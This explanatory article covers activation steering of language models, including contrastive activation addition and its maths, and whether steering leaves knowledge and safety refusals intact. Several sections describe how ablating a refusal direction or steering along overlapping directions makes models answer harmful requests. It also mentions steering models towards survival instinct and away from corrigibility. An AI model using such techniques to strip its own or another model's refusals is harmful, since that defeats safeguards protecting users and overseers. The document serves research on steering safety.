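# Steering a language model from outside: does it leave the model's knowledge and safety intact?

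## What does it mean to control a language model from outside?

A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training the model on large amounts of text. Someone who wants the model to flatter its users less, for example, can train it further, which changes the weights, or leave the weights alone and intervene while the model runs. An external controller is anything that intervenes in this second way. It can be instructions placed before the user's question, code that edits the model's internal calculations, or code that adjusts the final probabilities. The model it acts on, whose weights stay fixed, is called the underlying model.

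External control is quick to try and easy to undo. The weights hold what the model learned in training, including its knowledge and its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Advocates of external control often argue that, because it leaves the weights unchanged, it can change the model's behavior without affecting either. Researchers have tested this claim mostly by steering the internal activations of openly downloadable models with 2 to 70 billion weights, which the developers had already trained to follow instructions. Much less evidence exists about proprietary models, because the companies that sell access to them seldom let outsiders reach the internals.

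### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. This starting vector, called the embedding, is the same wherever the token occurs. It then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts it in two steps. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward step processes each token's vector on its own.

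Each of the two steps computes a correction and adds it to the vector rather than replacing it, so the vector is a running total of what the model has computed about that token so far. This running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) built its analysis of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, around the residual stream. McCormick (2025) explains that the final vector equals the input embedding plus weighted sums of everything the attention steps and the feed-forward neurons contributed. *Talking Heads*, a study of communication between layers, found that models write features into small subspaces of the stream and that later layers read them out again.

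Steering depends on this design. If someone adds a vector to the stream at layer 13, the vector is still part of the total at layer 14, and every later layer takes it as input together with what the model computed itself. The later layers respond to their input non-linearly and compute different corrections from the ones they would otherwise have made, so the effects are less simple than the addition.

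After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities: the probability of token $k$ with score $z_k$ is

$$P_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a vocabulary has three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model picks a token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again.

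A language model uses the same weights for every input, but it computes a new set of temporary values, called activations, from each one. The residual stream is the most important of these activations.

### Three places to intervene, and fine-tuning

The prompt is the most familiar place to intervene. A developer can write a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's input, or add a few worked examples for the model to imitate. This works with any model, including one available only through a web service. In *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a method that uses three examples and one system prompt to bring a model that has only been pretrained to about the level of a fine-tuned one. They also caution that prompting depends on hand-crafted text and takes up room in the model's limited input window.

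Second, the controller can change the model's activations as it runs, such as the residual stream or some other internal value. This requires access to the internals, which in practice means a model whose weights are public. The controller can also act at the end, on the output probabilities, by raising or lowering the scores of particular tokens before the model picks one.

Pan and colleagues divide the field a little differently, by whether a method works before, during or after the model generates text. Their middle category combines changes to activations and output scores. These should be treated separately because an edit to the activations feeds into every later layer, whereas an edit to the scores happens after all the layers have run for that token. Their last category contains filters that check or rewrite a finished answer without changing how the model produced it.

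A prompt also changes the activations, but the model computes them from text, as it did throughout its training. A controller that writes directly into the residual stream can produce activations that no text would have produced, and this is the source of several concerns about steering.

Fine-tuning is the standard alternative to external control. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) defines it as updating the model's parameters in a further phase of training. Supervised fine-tuning uses examples of good answers, while reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements about which of two answers is better. The line between fine-tuning and external control is not perfectly sharp, because low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources, keeps the original weight matrix frozen and trains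 a small matrix to add to it. Researchers generally count LoRA as fine-tuning because training produces the added matrix and the model then runs with altered weights, even though the original ones are preserved.

### Activation steering step by step

Most of the evidence concerns activation steering, and much of that concerns one method, contrastive activation addition (CAA). Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced CAA in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* and tried it on Meta's Llama 2 Chat models for seven behaviours: sycophancy (agreeing with the user for the sake of agreeing), refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction by one's operators), survival instinct, a preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems.

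The first step is to collect contrast pairs. Each pair starts from a question with two answer options, one showing the behaviour and the other its opposite. For example, one question for corrigibility tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang, and asks whether it consents. The experimenter writes the question out twice, once followed by the letter of the "yes" option and once by the letter of the "no" option. The two texts differ only in that letter, so subtracting the activations on one from those on the other cancels out what they share, such as topic, wording and length. Activations on an "A" always differ from activations on a "B", so the option showing the behaviour has to be labelled "A" about as often as "B" for that difference to cancel as well.

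Next, the experimenter runs the model on both texts and records the residual stream at the answer letter, at some layer $L$. For question $p_i$ with the behaviour-showing answer $c_i^+$ and the opposite answer $c_i^-$, call the recorded activations $a_L(p_i, c_i^+)$ and $a_L(p_i, c_i^-)$. The steering vector is the average difference over all $N$ pairs:

$$v_L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a_L(p_i, c_i^{+}) - a_L(p_i, c_i^{-})\right]$$

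Averaging over many pairs is the main improvement on an earlier method, Activation Addition, which used the difference from a single pair of prompts and so also captured incidental features of that pair. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) built vectors for the same seven behaviours, using 204 to 900 pairs for each.

The last step is to use the vector. While the model writes its answer, the controller adds a multiple of $v_L$ to the residual stream at layer $L$, at every token position after the user's prompt:

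$$h' = h + \alpha v_L$$

Here $h$ is the activation the model computed, $h'$ is the one the next layer receives, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it.

A toy model whose residual stream has three entries shows the arithmetic. Suppose that two contrast pairs give these activations:

| | Answer shows the behaviour | Answer shows the opposite | Difference |
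|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (3.0, 2.4, 5.0) | (1.0, 1.0, 5.0) | (2.0, 1.4, 0) |
| Pair 2 | (3.3, 1.0, −4.0) | (0.5, 1.0, −4.0) | (2.8, 0, 0) |

The average difference is $v$ = (2.4, 0.7, 0). In this made-up model, the first entry tracks the behaviour and the third tracks the topic of the question. The topic differs greatly between the two pairs but not within them, so its entry in $v$ is 0. The second entry tracks something else, say the formality of the answer, which happened to differ within one of the pairs and so left 0.7 in the vector. On a new prompt, the model computes $h$ = (0, 6, 8). The controller changes this to (2.4, 6.7, 8) with $\alpha = 1$, to (4.8, 7.4, 8) with $\alpha = 2$, and to (−2.4, 5.3, 8) with $\alpha = -1$. The behaviour changes as intended, but the formality also changes a little. This is a side effect, a change in something other than the target.

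A real steering vector has thousands of entries (4,096 in Llama 2 7B Chat), and none of them are labeled, so nobody can simply inspect the vector and delete the unwanted part.

In the toy model, the controller adds the same 2.4 to the first entry whether that entry was 0 or 5. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as a major weakness of CAA. Because the method does not account for how much of the behaviour is already present, the strength setting does not fully determine how the steered model will behave.

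The experimenter still has to choose the layer and the strength, largely by trial and error. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. The best layer differs between model families. Raj found it between layers 11 and 16 in three models with 32 layers each, but between layers 17 and 19 in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which has 28. Panickssery and colleagues also limited the range of strengths because they noticed that large multipliers made the text worse, according to both human readers and the GPT-4 model that scored the answers.

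Within that range the method often works. On 50 held-out questions, the larger model gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with a strength of +1 and 0.45 with −1. For survival instinct the three figures were 0.35, 0.63 and 0.28. Steering worked less well for sycophancy. Subtracting the vector lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding the vector also lowered it slightly, to 0.60.

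Procedures with the same name vary in their details. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) extends CAA to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and describes adding the vector at every token position, whereas Panickssery and colleagues add it only after the user's prompt. A side effect measured under one variant may be larger or smaller under another.

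### Why strength needs a yardstick

A paper may report steering a model "with a multiplier of 2". A reader can learn almost nothing from that number alone, because its effect depends on the length of the steering vector and the size of the activations at the chosen layer. Panickssery and colleagues list this problem among their limitations. They rescaled their vectors to equal length across all seven behaviours, but they did not correct for the growth of the residual stream, which is generally roughly exponential from layer to layer.

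Raj deals with it by stating strength as a fraction. Let $r$ be the average length of the unsteered activations at the layer in question. The relative strength is

$$\eta = \frac{\lVert \alpha v \rVert}{r}$$

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the toy model, $v$ has a length of $\sqrt{2.4^2 + 0.7^2} = 2.5$, and the activation (0, 6, 8) has a length of 10. If 10 is typical for the layer, a multiplier of 1 gives $\eta = 0.25$: the controller pushes the stream by a quarter of its normal size. At a later layer where activations have a typical length of 40, the same vector with the same multiplier gives about 0.06, a push that the model might hardly register. To match the earlier push there, the experimenter would need a multiplier of 4. When Raj wanted to compare the effects of steering at different depths and in different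 models, he held $\eta$ at 0.20 throughout and let the multiplier vary.

Relative strength makes doses comparable, but two equal doses can have different effects because a vector's direction matters as well as its length. In one control, Raj replaced each steering vector with random vectors of the same length. The real vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while the random ones changed it by about 0.001.

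### What frozen weights guarantee

Pan and colleagues make the usual argument for external control. Fine-tuning can overwrite what a model learned earlier, so methods that leave the parameters unchanged, or adjust them only slightly, better preserve the original knowledge. They present this as a consequence of how the methods work. Although they are sympathetic to external control, they treat the question as unsettled, listing preserving general capabilities among the open challenges in the same survey.

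Part of the difficulty is that the claim bundles together four statements, which need different kinds of evidence:

1. The weights do not change.
2. The knowledge stored in the weights stays usable while the controller is running.
3. The model goes on refusing harmful requests.
4. Knowledge and refusals both hold up on inputs unlike those that went into building the controller.

Steering a model from outside leaves its weights unchanged by construction. This is useful because setting the steering strength to zero restores the original model exactly, whereas the developer of a fine-tuned model needs to have kept a copy. But this guarantee applies only when the controller is switched off. People who argue that frozen weights mean intact knowledge are talking about the model with the controller switched on, and a little algebra shows how much the two differ.

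Inside a transformer, the basic operation takes an input vector $h$, multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a fixed vector $b$, the bias, which is itself one of the model's weights. Steering adds $\alpha v$ to the result:

$$Wh + b + \alpha v = Wh + (b + \alpha v)$$

The right-hand side is what the model would compute if someone had edited the bias instead of the activations. *Steering Llama-2 with contrastive activation additions* (Panickssery, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) describes its method, CAA, as adding a vector to one bias term. More precisely, CAA behaves like a bias edit that takes effect where the user's prompt ends. While the controller runs, an observer could not tell from the model's output whether the change came from a steering vector or from altered weights.

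Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, extend the point by writing fine-tuning, LoRA and steering as cases of one formula, in which a multiplier scales some change to $W$, to $b$, or to both:

$$(W + m_1\,\Delta W)\,h + (b + m_2\,\Delta b)$$

Ordinary fine-tuning of a layer changes both terms. LoRA changes only $W$, by adding the product of two thin matrices, and steering changes only $b$. A layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs has nearly 17 million adjustable numbers under fine-tuning, about 65,000 under LoRA at a typical setting (rank 8), and 4,096 under steering. The shift from a weight update depends on the input, because $\Delta W$ multiplies $h$, whereas a plain steering vector adds the same shift for every input.

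These facts could count for or against the preservation claim. A constant shift with 4,096 numbers has far less room to change what a model knows than an update with 17 million. But training a small number of parameters can evidently have a large effect. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives an approximate equivalence between changes to weights and changes to activations, which holds for small changes and may break down for large ones. It also reports a trained form of steering that came within 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of the accuracy of full fine-tuning while training only 0.04 per cent as many parameters. An intervention that can stand in for fine-tuning may well be able to do some of the same damage.

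The facts remain encoded in the weights, but the model has to retrieve them through layers that now receive shifted input, so whether the knowledge stays usable has to be tested by experiment. Xu and colleagues separate two things that steering can alter. Preference is the model's leaning towards the target, such as praise over complaint in a restaurant review. Utility is its ability to write a coherent, relevant review of either kind. In their experiments on two instruction-tuned models of 7 and 9 billion parameters, utility was generally highest with little or no steering and declined as the strength grew in either direction, even though the steering vectors left every original weight unchanged.

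Steering can remove a model's refusals just as completely. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction by taking the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They then removed that direction from the residual stream at every layer and token position. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions before this intervention, but afterward they refused fewer and produced unsafe answers. Because this was a deliberate attack, a vector for politeness or brevity might not have a similar effect. But the result shows that leaving a model's weights unchanged does not guarantee that its safety stays intact.

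The fourth statement concerns distribution shift, a difference between the inputs used to build a controller and those it receives in use. A CAA vector comes from short two-option questions, but users send long conversations, code and requests in other languages. Testing the vector on more two-option questions reveals little about its effects on these other inputs. Tests on them are easy to leave out. For example, the limitations section of *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* lists distribution shift among the broader side effects that the work did not study comprehensively.

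Whether a method preserves knowledge also depends on the baseline. Pan and colleagues say that training-free methods preserve knowledge better than fine-tuning does. A controller could lower a model's score on a knowledge test by several points and still do less damage than fine-tuning would have. Someone who wants to add a controller to a working product needs to compare the steered model with the same model without steering.

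### Whose refusals?

People sometimes use the phrase "base-model safety" for what steering should leave alone, but the phrase can mislead. In the technical sense, a base model has only gone through pretraining, the first phase, in which it learns to predict text. Nearly all steering experiments use models with further training. Panickssery and colleagues steered versions of Llama 2 that Meta had trained with RLHF for safety, and all four of Raj's models were instruction-tuned. The refusals at stake are those of the model being steered, and developers trained most of them in on purpose.

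Later training apparently accounts for only part of a chat model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on an online forum, reports that base models refused 48 per cent of harmful requests on average, against 90 per cent for the chat versions of the same models. Both kinds refused 3 per cent of harmless requests. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the later training seems to have reinforced an existing refusal mechanism, while in LLaMA 1 7B it seems to have added new machinery. LLaMA 1 7B learned from text older than November 2022, so its training data cannot have contained ChatGPT's output. One explanation for the contrast is that newer base models picked up some of their refusing from chatbot transcripts in their training data.

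An experiment on a chat model can show whether a controller disturbs trained refusals, but it is weak evidence about a base model, which has fewer refusals to lose. Trained refusals are fragile even without steering. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) cites earlier findings that further fine-tuning can undermine them, even when the new training data look harmless, and that carefully worded prompts can get around them. A controller that weakens refusals therefore adds to an existing weakness in the model.

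### How researchers measure what survives

Five measures recur in the experiments.

| Measure | What it measures | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge and problem-solving: how well the model does on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects | Higher |
| GSM8K | Step-by-step reasoning: the share of school-level maths word problems for which the model reaches the right number | Higher |
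| Perplexity | Quality of prediction: how unexpected the model finds ordinary written text | Lower |
| Attack success rate | The share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing | Lower |
| False refusal rate | The share of harmless requests that the model refuses | Lower |

Tests with the same name can differ. MMLU usually offers four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent. Panickssery and colleagues cut the options to two, drew ten questions from each subject and recorded the average probability that the model gave to the right answer. Their unsteered model scored 0.63, while guessing would score 0.50. Because the model starts only 0.13 above chance, a drop of a few hundredths removes a sizeable part of its margin over guessing.

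GSM8K is more demanding than MMLU because the model has to write out a chain of steps, and a mistake in one can spoil the rest. It is also slow to run, so researchers are tempted to use small samples. Raj used 64 problems for each setting, so each problem is worth more than 1.5 percentage points, and a modest decline in any one setting is hard to tell from noise.

To compute perplexity, one takes a real text, notes the probability $p_t$ that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the logarithms over all $T$ tokens:

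$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right)$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in twenty has a perplexity of 20. Perplexities are not comparable between models that split text into different tokens, so the meaningful comparison is between the same model with and without steering. None of these capability measures can replace the others. Raj chose steering strengths that kept losses on three multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, within a fixed limit, and found that on average the same settings still raised perplexity and lowered GSM8K scores.

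The two safety measures should be reported together, because it is easy to do well on either one alone. A controller that makes the model refuse everything lowers the attack success rate to zero but raises the false refusal rate to 100 per cent. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a distinct direction in activation space for each of eleven types of refusal, from safety refusals to cases where the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague. Yet steering along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing more of what the model should refuse and refusing more of what it should not.

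Attack success also depends on what counts as an answer. A heavily steered model may respond to a harmful request with text that doesn't refuse but is useless to an attacker. A scorer that checks only for refusal phrases would count this as a successful attack, while one that checks for harmful content would not. Arditi and colleagues report separate scores for refusal and safety, which distinguishes useless replies from harmful ones.

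## Why might behaviour and knowledge be separable inside a model, and why might they not be?

Steering leaves a model's knowledge usable only if the added vector does not disturb the calculations that retrieve facts. The main reason to think this possible comes from geometry. According to the linear representation hypothesis, which Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, take as their starting point, a language model represents a high-level concept such as joy or honesty as a direction in the space of its activations. How strongly an activation $h$ expresses the concept is then a single number, its coordinate along that direction. If $u$ is a vector of length 1 pointing in the concept's direction, the coordinate is the dot product $h \cdot u$, and steering changes it as follows:

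$$(h + \alpha v)\cdot u = h\cdot u + \alpha\,(v\cdot u)$$

When $v$ and $u$ are at right angles, $v \cdot u$ is zero and the coordinate stays the same at any steering strength. So if the directions a model uses to look up facts were all at right angles to the direction for joy, a controller could make the model's output more joyful without changing its knowledge.

The success of CAA shows that moving the activations along one direction changes a trait, but not that it leaves everything else unchanged. The distinction that Xu and colleagues draw between preference and utility doesn't show this either, because they assume the two are separable in order to measure them. They treat the probability of a glowing restaurant review as the probability of writing a competent review multiplied by the probability of praising rather than complaining. They justify this by citing earlier work that treated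 concept directions as being at right angles to one another.

### Shifting a disposition and supplying a fact

Bas and Novak (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. They steered Meta's Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 targets. Some were dispositions, such as extraversion, neuroticism, sycophancy and deception. Others were identities, either types (a pirate, a vegan advocate) or real people (Marie Curie, Alan Turing), and the rest were formatting habits such as double spacing. They built each vector at layer 15 much as in CAA, from five prompts that elicited the behaviour and five that elicited its opposite or something neutral, each paired with 20 questions. They compared the steered model with the same model given a plain instruction of the form "You are ...". GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how well they showed the target.

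| Type of target | Steered | Prompted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 | +2.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour (deception, sycophancy and so on) | 71.3 | 69.4 | +1.9 |
| Types of person | 67.1 | 88.7 | −21.6 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 | −37.7 |

Steering worked as well as prompting for dispositions but much worse for identities. Bas and Novak conclude that a steering vector can change how a model speaks but cannot supply the substance of an identity, such as the fact that Marie Curie discovered radium. This is plausibly because a name in the prompt passes through every layer of the model, including any that retrieve facts about the person, whereas the steering vector is added about halfway through and is the same whatever the user asks.

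This distinction is useful, but it does not imply that steering leaves existing knowledge unharmed. Bas and Novak tested whether a vector could bring out facts about Marie Curie. Preservation would mean, for example, that a model steered towards extraversion can still say who discovered radium, but they did not test the steered model's factual knowledge. The result for public figures could even be evidence against preservation. The prompted model scored 89.1, so its weights evidently held enough information to imitate these people. The steered model may have scored lower because the vector never triggered retrieval of those facts or because it disrupted retrieval, and the trait score does not show which.

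They also measured relevance and coherence, and steered answers scored poorly on both. Across all trials, steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance to the question, against 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models (the second was GPT-4). Coherence averaged 49.3, against about 88. Both scores fell steeply as the multiplier rose from 1 to 20, so these averages probably overstate the damage at a well-chosen strength. But an answer that doesn't address the question is weak evidence that the knowledge behind it survived.

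Some dispositions also affect how a model uses its knowledge. Hallucination was among the easiest targets to amplify, and steering raised its score by more than 60 points relative to prompting. A model steered to hallucinate still has the facts in its weights, but it gives the user made-up answers. This would be a problem even if dispositions were perfectly separate from stored facts.

### Overlapping directions

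The simplest objection to the geometric argument is that a space with 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. A language model probably represents many more concepts than that, so some of their directions must overlap, an arrangement researchers call superposition. It works well because most pairs of directions can be nearly at right angles and few concepts matter at any one time. A steering vector disturbs this arrangement by pushing hard along one direction on every token.

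Suppose that a trait vector $v$ and the refusal direction $u$ both have length 1, and that the cosine of the angle between them is −0.3. They point mostly in unrelated directions, but strengthening the trait slightly weakens refusal. Suppose too that a harmful request gives an activation with a refusal coordinate of 4, and that the model refuses whenever the coordinate is above 2. Real models need not have so sharp a threshold. Adding $v$ at strength 10 gives

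$$4 + 10 \times (-0.3) = 1$$

and the model answers the request. At strength 5 the coordinate is 2.5 and the model still refuses. The switch comes at a strength of about 6.7. An experimenter who tested only strengths up to 5 would see no change in refusals and might conclude that the trait and refusal were separate. A less blatant request that starts at 3 would get through much earlier, at a strength of about 3.3, so a test made up of flagrant requests would miss the first failures.

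This mechanism appears to contribute to the measured safety losses, since *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that these losses correlate with the overlap between the steering vector and the refusal direction. It may not be the whole explanation, because *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) found that removing the refusal direction from a steering vector does not fully restore safety.

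Overlap is also a poor explanation for any harm from random vectors. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which for 4,096 dimensions is 1/64, or 0.016. In the example above, a random vector at strength 10 would move the refusal coordinate by about 0.16, from 4 to about 3.84 or 4.16. It would reach the threshold only at a strength of about 128, and only if it pointed in the right direction. If random vectors of ordinary strength damage a model, the damage must have another cause.

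Learned directions overlap far more than random ones. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) measured this in six instruction-tuned models of 7 to 70 billion parameters in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*. Their main experiment used five categories of request a model might refuse: harmful, copyright-infringing, sexually explicit, deceptive, and against policy. They gave the model each request twice, once with an instruction to comply and once with one to follow safety policies, and recorded the difference in activations. They described each category by two directions because a single direction missed much of the structure.

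Before comparing the categories, they removed the directions most closely tied to the general decision to refuse or comply, which would otherwise have made every category look alike. They measured the remaining overlap as an average squared cosine, which is 0 for two planes at right angles and 1 for identical planes. To measure side effects, they deleted one category's plane from the activations and recorded the change in the model's log-odds between the words "REFUSE" and "COMPLY" for that category and the other four.

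| Model | Overlap between categories | Shift in the category itself | Average shift in the others | Average shift from deleting a random plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.667 | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.266 | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.332 | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 |

The side effects were almost as large as the intended effects. A shift of 3.71 in log-odds multiplies or divides the odds of refusing by about 41. Random planes overlapped by only about 0.0005, as expected from the geometry of two-dimensional planes in a space of this size.

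The side effects were also lopsided. In Gemma 2 9B, deleting the plane for deceptive requests strongly affected how the model treated explicit and harmful ones, while the reverse deletions had little effect. Overlap did not reliably predict the size of an effect. Large effects occurred mainly where two planes overlapped and the deleted one also lay close to the refuse-or-comply decision. This pattern also varied between models. The correlation between overlap and effect size was about 0.35 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.21 in Gemma 3 27B, while Mistral Small 24B showed a different trend.

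These results concern whether one behaviour can be separated from another, not whether behaviour can be separated from knowledge. The five categories are all varieties of refusal, so some overlap is unsurprising, although Sharma and colleagues saw broadly similar patterns with sycophancy. Deleting a plane is also a different operation from adding a vector. A random plane contains only about 2 per cent of any activation's length, so deleting it was bound to have little effect. The tiny shifts in the last column are therefore little evidence of what happens when a controller adds a random vector of substantial length.

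### Activations outside the usual range

Steering can create activations that no text would produce, and nothing in a model's training made its later layers respond sensibly to them. Steering could therefore disrupt the model's knowledge even if the steering vector is at right angles to every direction that matters for knowledge.

Part of the effect comes from normalisation, in which current models rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each attention or feed-forward step. If a controller makes the stream longer by adding a large vector, the rescaling shrinks everything that was already there. Suppose that the activation in the refusal example has a length of 50, and that the steering vector is at right angles both to it and to the refusal direction. At strength 10 (a relative strength $\eta$ of 0.2), the stream grows to about 51, and rescaling reduces the refusal coordinate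 from 4 to 3.92. At strength 50 the coordinate falls to 2.83, and at about 87 it drops below the threshold of 2. The other coordinates, including those that represent facts and the user's question, shrink in the same proportion. So a vector with no overlap can still do damage, but in this example it takes thirteen times the strength that the overlapping vector needed. This dilution would not account for much harm at $\eta = 0.2$.

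Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that when a controller steers every token position, increasing the strength without limit makes the model's output depend only on the steering vector and not on the prompt. At a multiplier of 200, they found that the most likely next tokens for models steered towards joy included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", regardless of the prompt.

Xu and colleagues offer an account of the range in between. They assume that the activations for inputs a model handles well lie near a thin, curved region of activation space, which they call the activation manifold. As steering moves an activation away from this region, the later layers become less able to process it. They describe the decline with a validity factor $D$, which is 1 when the activation is in the region and falls towards 0 as it leaves. For positive strengths they use

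$$D(\alpha) = \left(1 + \frac{(\alpha - a)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}$$

where $a$ is the strength at which the steered activation lies in the region, $L$ sets how far it can stray before the decline begins, and $p$ sets how fast the decline is. Negative strengths have their own three constants. Utility, measured in log-odds, then follows $D$ alone, because Xu and colleagues take the steering vector to be roughly at right angles to the direction for competent writing. Preference, also in log-odds, depends on the product of $D$ and a term that grows in proportion to the strength.

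Some made-up values show how the product behaves. Let $a = 0$, $L = 100$ and $p = 1$, and let each unit of strength add 1 to the preference before the decline is applied. At strength 2, $D$ is 0.96 and the net gain in preference is 1.9. The gain is 4 at strength 5 and peaks at 5 at strength 10. Steering harder than that reduces it, and at strength 20 it is back to 4 because $D$ has fallen to 0.2. Bas and Novak observed a similar pattern in trait scores, which rose at small multipliers, peaked and then fell, while relevance and coherence only declined.

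Xu and colleagues fitted these formulas to their measurements on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, and in most settings the curves explained more than 95 per cent of the variation. This gives their account only limited support, because the decline alone has six adjustable constants, and a smooth curve with that much freedom can match many shapes. They did not measure how far the steered activations were from the usual range, so the region's existence remains an assumption. They found curves of much the same shape when they scaled up LoRA and other weight changes instead of a steering vector. If their account is right, the danger comes from the size of the shift in the activations, whether or not the weights are frozen.

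Keeping activations within their usual range would not be enough for safety either. *Steering Externalities* (2026) describes how a vector built for a harmless purpose can move the activations for harmful requests towards the region that harmless requests normally occupy. The later layers can still process these activations normally, but they process the harmful requests as harmless ones.

### Redirected attention

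Steering could also interfere with how a model brings information together. In an attention step, the current token's activation yields a query vector $q$, and each earlier token $i$ yields a key vector $k_i$. The dot product of the two is a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights that determine how much information the model copies from each token. The query comes from multiplying the activation by a matrix $W_Q$. Leaving normalisation aside, steering therefore changes the score for token $i$ to

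$$(W_Q h)\cdot k_i + \alpha\,(W_Q v)\cdot k_i$$

The second term differs from token to token, so the vector raises some scores more than others. Suppose a question contains two tokens: a name with a score of 2, which identifies the person the question is about, and a filler word with a score of 0. Their attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If steering raises the filler word's score by 3 and leaves the name's score unchanged, the weights become 0.27 for the name and 0.73 for the filler word. The facts about the person are still in the model's parameters, and the name is still in the prompt, but the model now copies information mostly from the filler word.

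CAA could make this worse because it adds the vector only after the user's prompt, which changes the keys of the answer tokens but not those of the question tokens. The attention scores between steered tokens then gain an extra term proportional to $\alpha^2$. If that term is positive, the model's attention shifts from the question towards its own recent words as the steering strength increases.

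These possibilities follow from the design of the transformer, but the size of the effect depends on the vector and the model. Redirected attention and dilution by normalisation would each produce the steep loss of relevance in Bas and Novak's experiment. To distinguish them, an experimenter could record the attention weights with and without steering, then restore the unsteered attention weights while leaving the steering vector in place. If the model's answers became relevant again, that would suggest that redirected attention had caused the loss.

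### Linear gains and quadratic losses

None of these mechanisms rules out a useful middle range, in which the vector is strong enough to change the behaviour but too weak to do much harm. In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) argue mathematically that such a range exists. They conclude that the target behaviour grows in proportion to the vector's strength, while helpfulness falls with the square of that strength. The square of a small number is much smaller than the number itself, so a weak vector can change the behaviour with little loss of helpfulness.

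They measure behaviour by a score $B$, the probability of a desired answer minus the probability of an undesired one, which runs from −1 to 1. Helpfulness is the probability of the correct answer to an unrelated question. Both results concern the last layer's activation, which steering at earlier layers has changed by some vector $\delta$, and they rest on three assumptions:

1. The length of $\delta$ is proportional to the steering strength: $\lVert\delta\rVert = \lambda\alpha$.
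2. On prompts related to the target behaviour, $\delta$ raises the score of every desired answer relative to every undesired one, by at least $\Delta$ for each unit of its length.
3. On unrelated questions, $\delta$ acts like random noise on the scores of the likeliest answers, and is as likely to favour a wrong answer as the right one.

The result for behaviour follows from the softmax formula. Raising one token's score by $x$ relative to another's multiplies the odds between them by $e^x$. Under the first two assumptions, steering therefore multiplies the odds of a desired answer by at least $e^{\Delta\lambda\alpha}$. Converting odds into the score $B$ gives

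$$B(\alpha) \ge \tanh\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\lambda\alpha + \operatorname{artanh} B_0\right)$$

where $B_0$ is the score without steering. (Wolf and colleagues leave out the factor of ½ when they state the theorem, but it appears in their proof. It changes the scale and not the shape.) The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight in the middle and flattens out at −1 and 1. The growth is thus approximately linear only in the middle of the range.

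For helpfulness, let the right answer have probability $P_0$ before steering, and suppose that there are two equally likely wrong answers. The noise raises the score of one of them by $x$ relative to the right answer and lowers the other's by $x$. The new probability of the right answer is

$$P = \frac{P_0}{P_0 + (1-P_0)\,\dfrac{e^{x}+e^{-x}}{2}} \qquad\text{with}\qquad \frac{e^{x}+e^{-x}}{2} \approx 1 + \frac{x^2}{2}$$

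The terms proportional to $x$ cancel because, to first order, one wrong answer gains what the other loses. The term proportional to $x^2$ remains. Since $x$ is proportional to the strength, the loss grows with the square of the strength. Wolf and colleagues prove a more general version, an upper limit on $P$ for any number of answers with unequal probabilities.

The table below uses invented constants for illustration. It assumes that the behaviour score starts at −0.5 and follows the S-shaped curve exactly, with $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\lambda = 0.5$, and that the right answer starts at a probability of 0.6, with $x = 0.3\alpha$.

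| Steering strength | Behaviour score | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1 | −0.05 | 0.59 |
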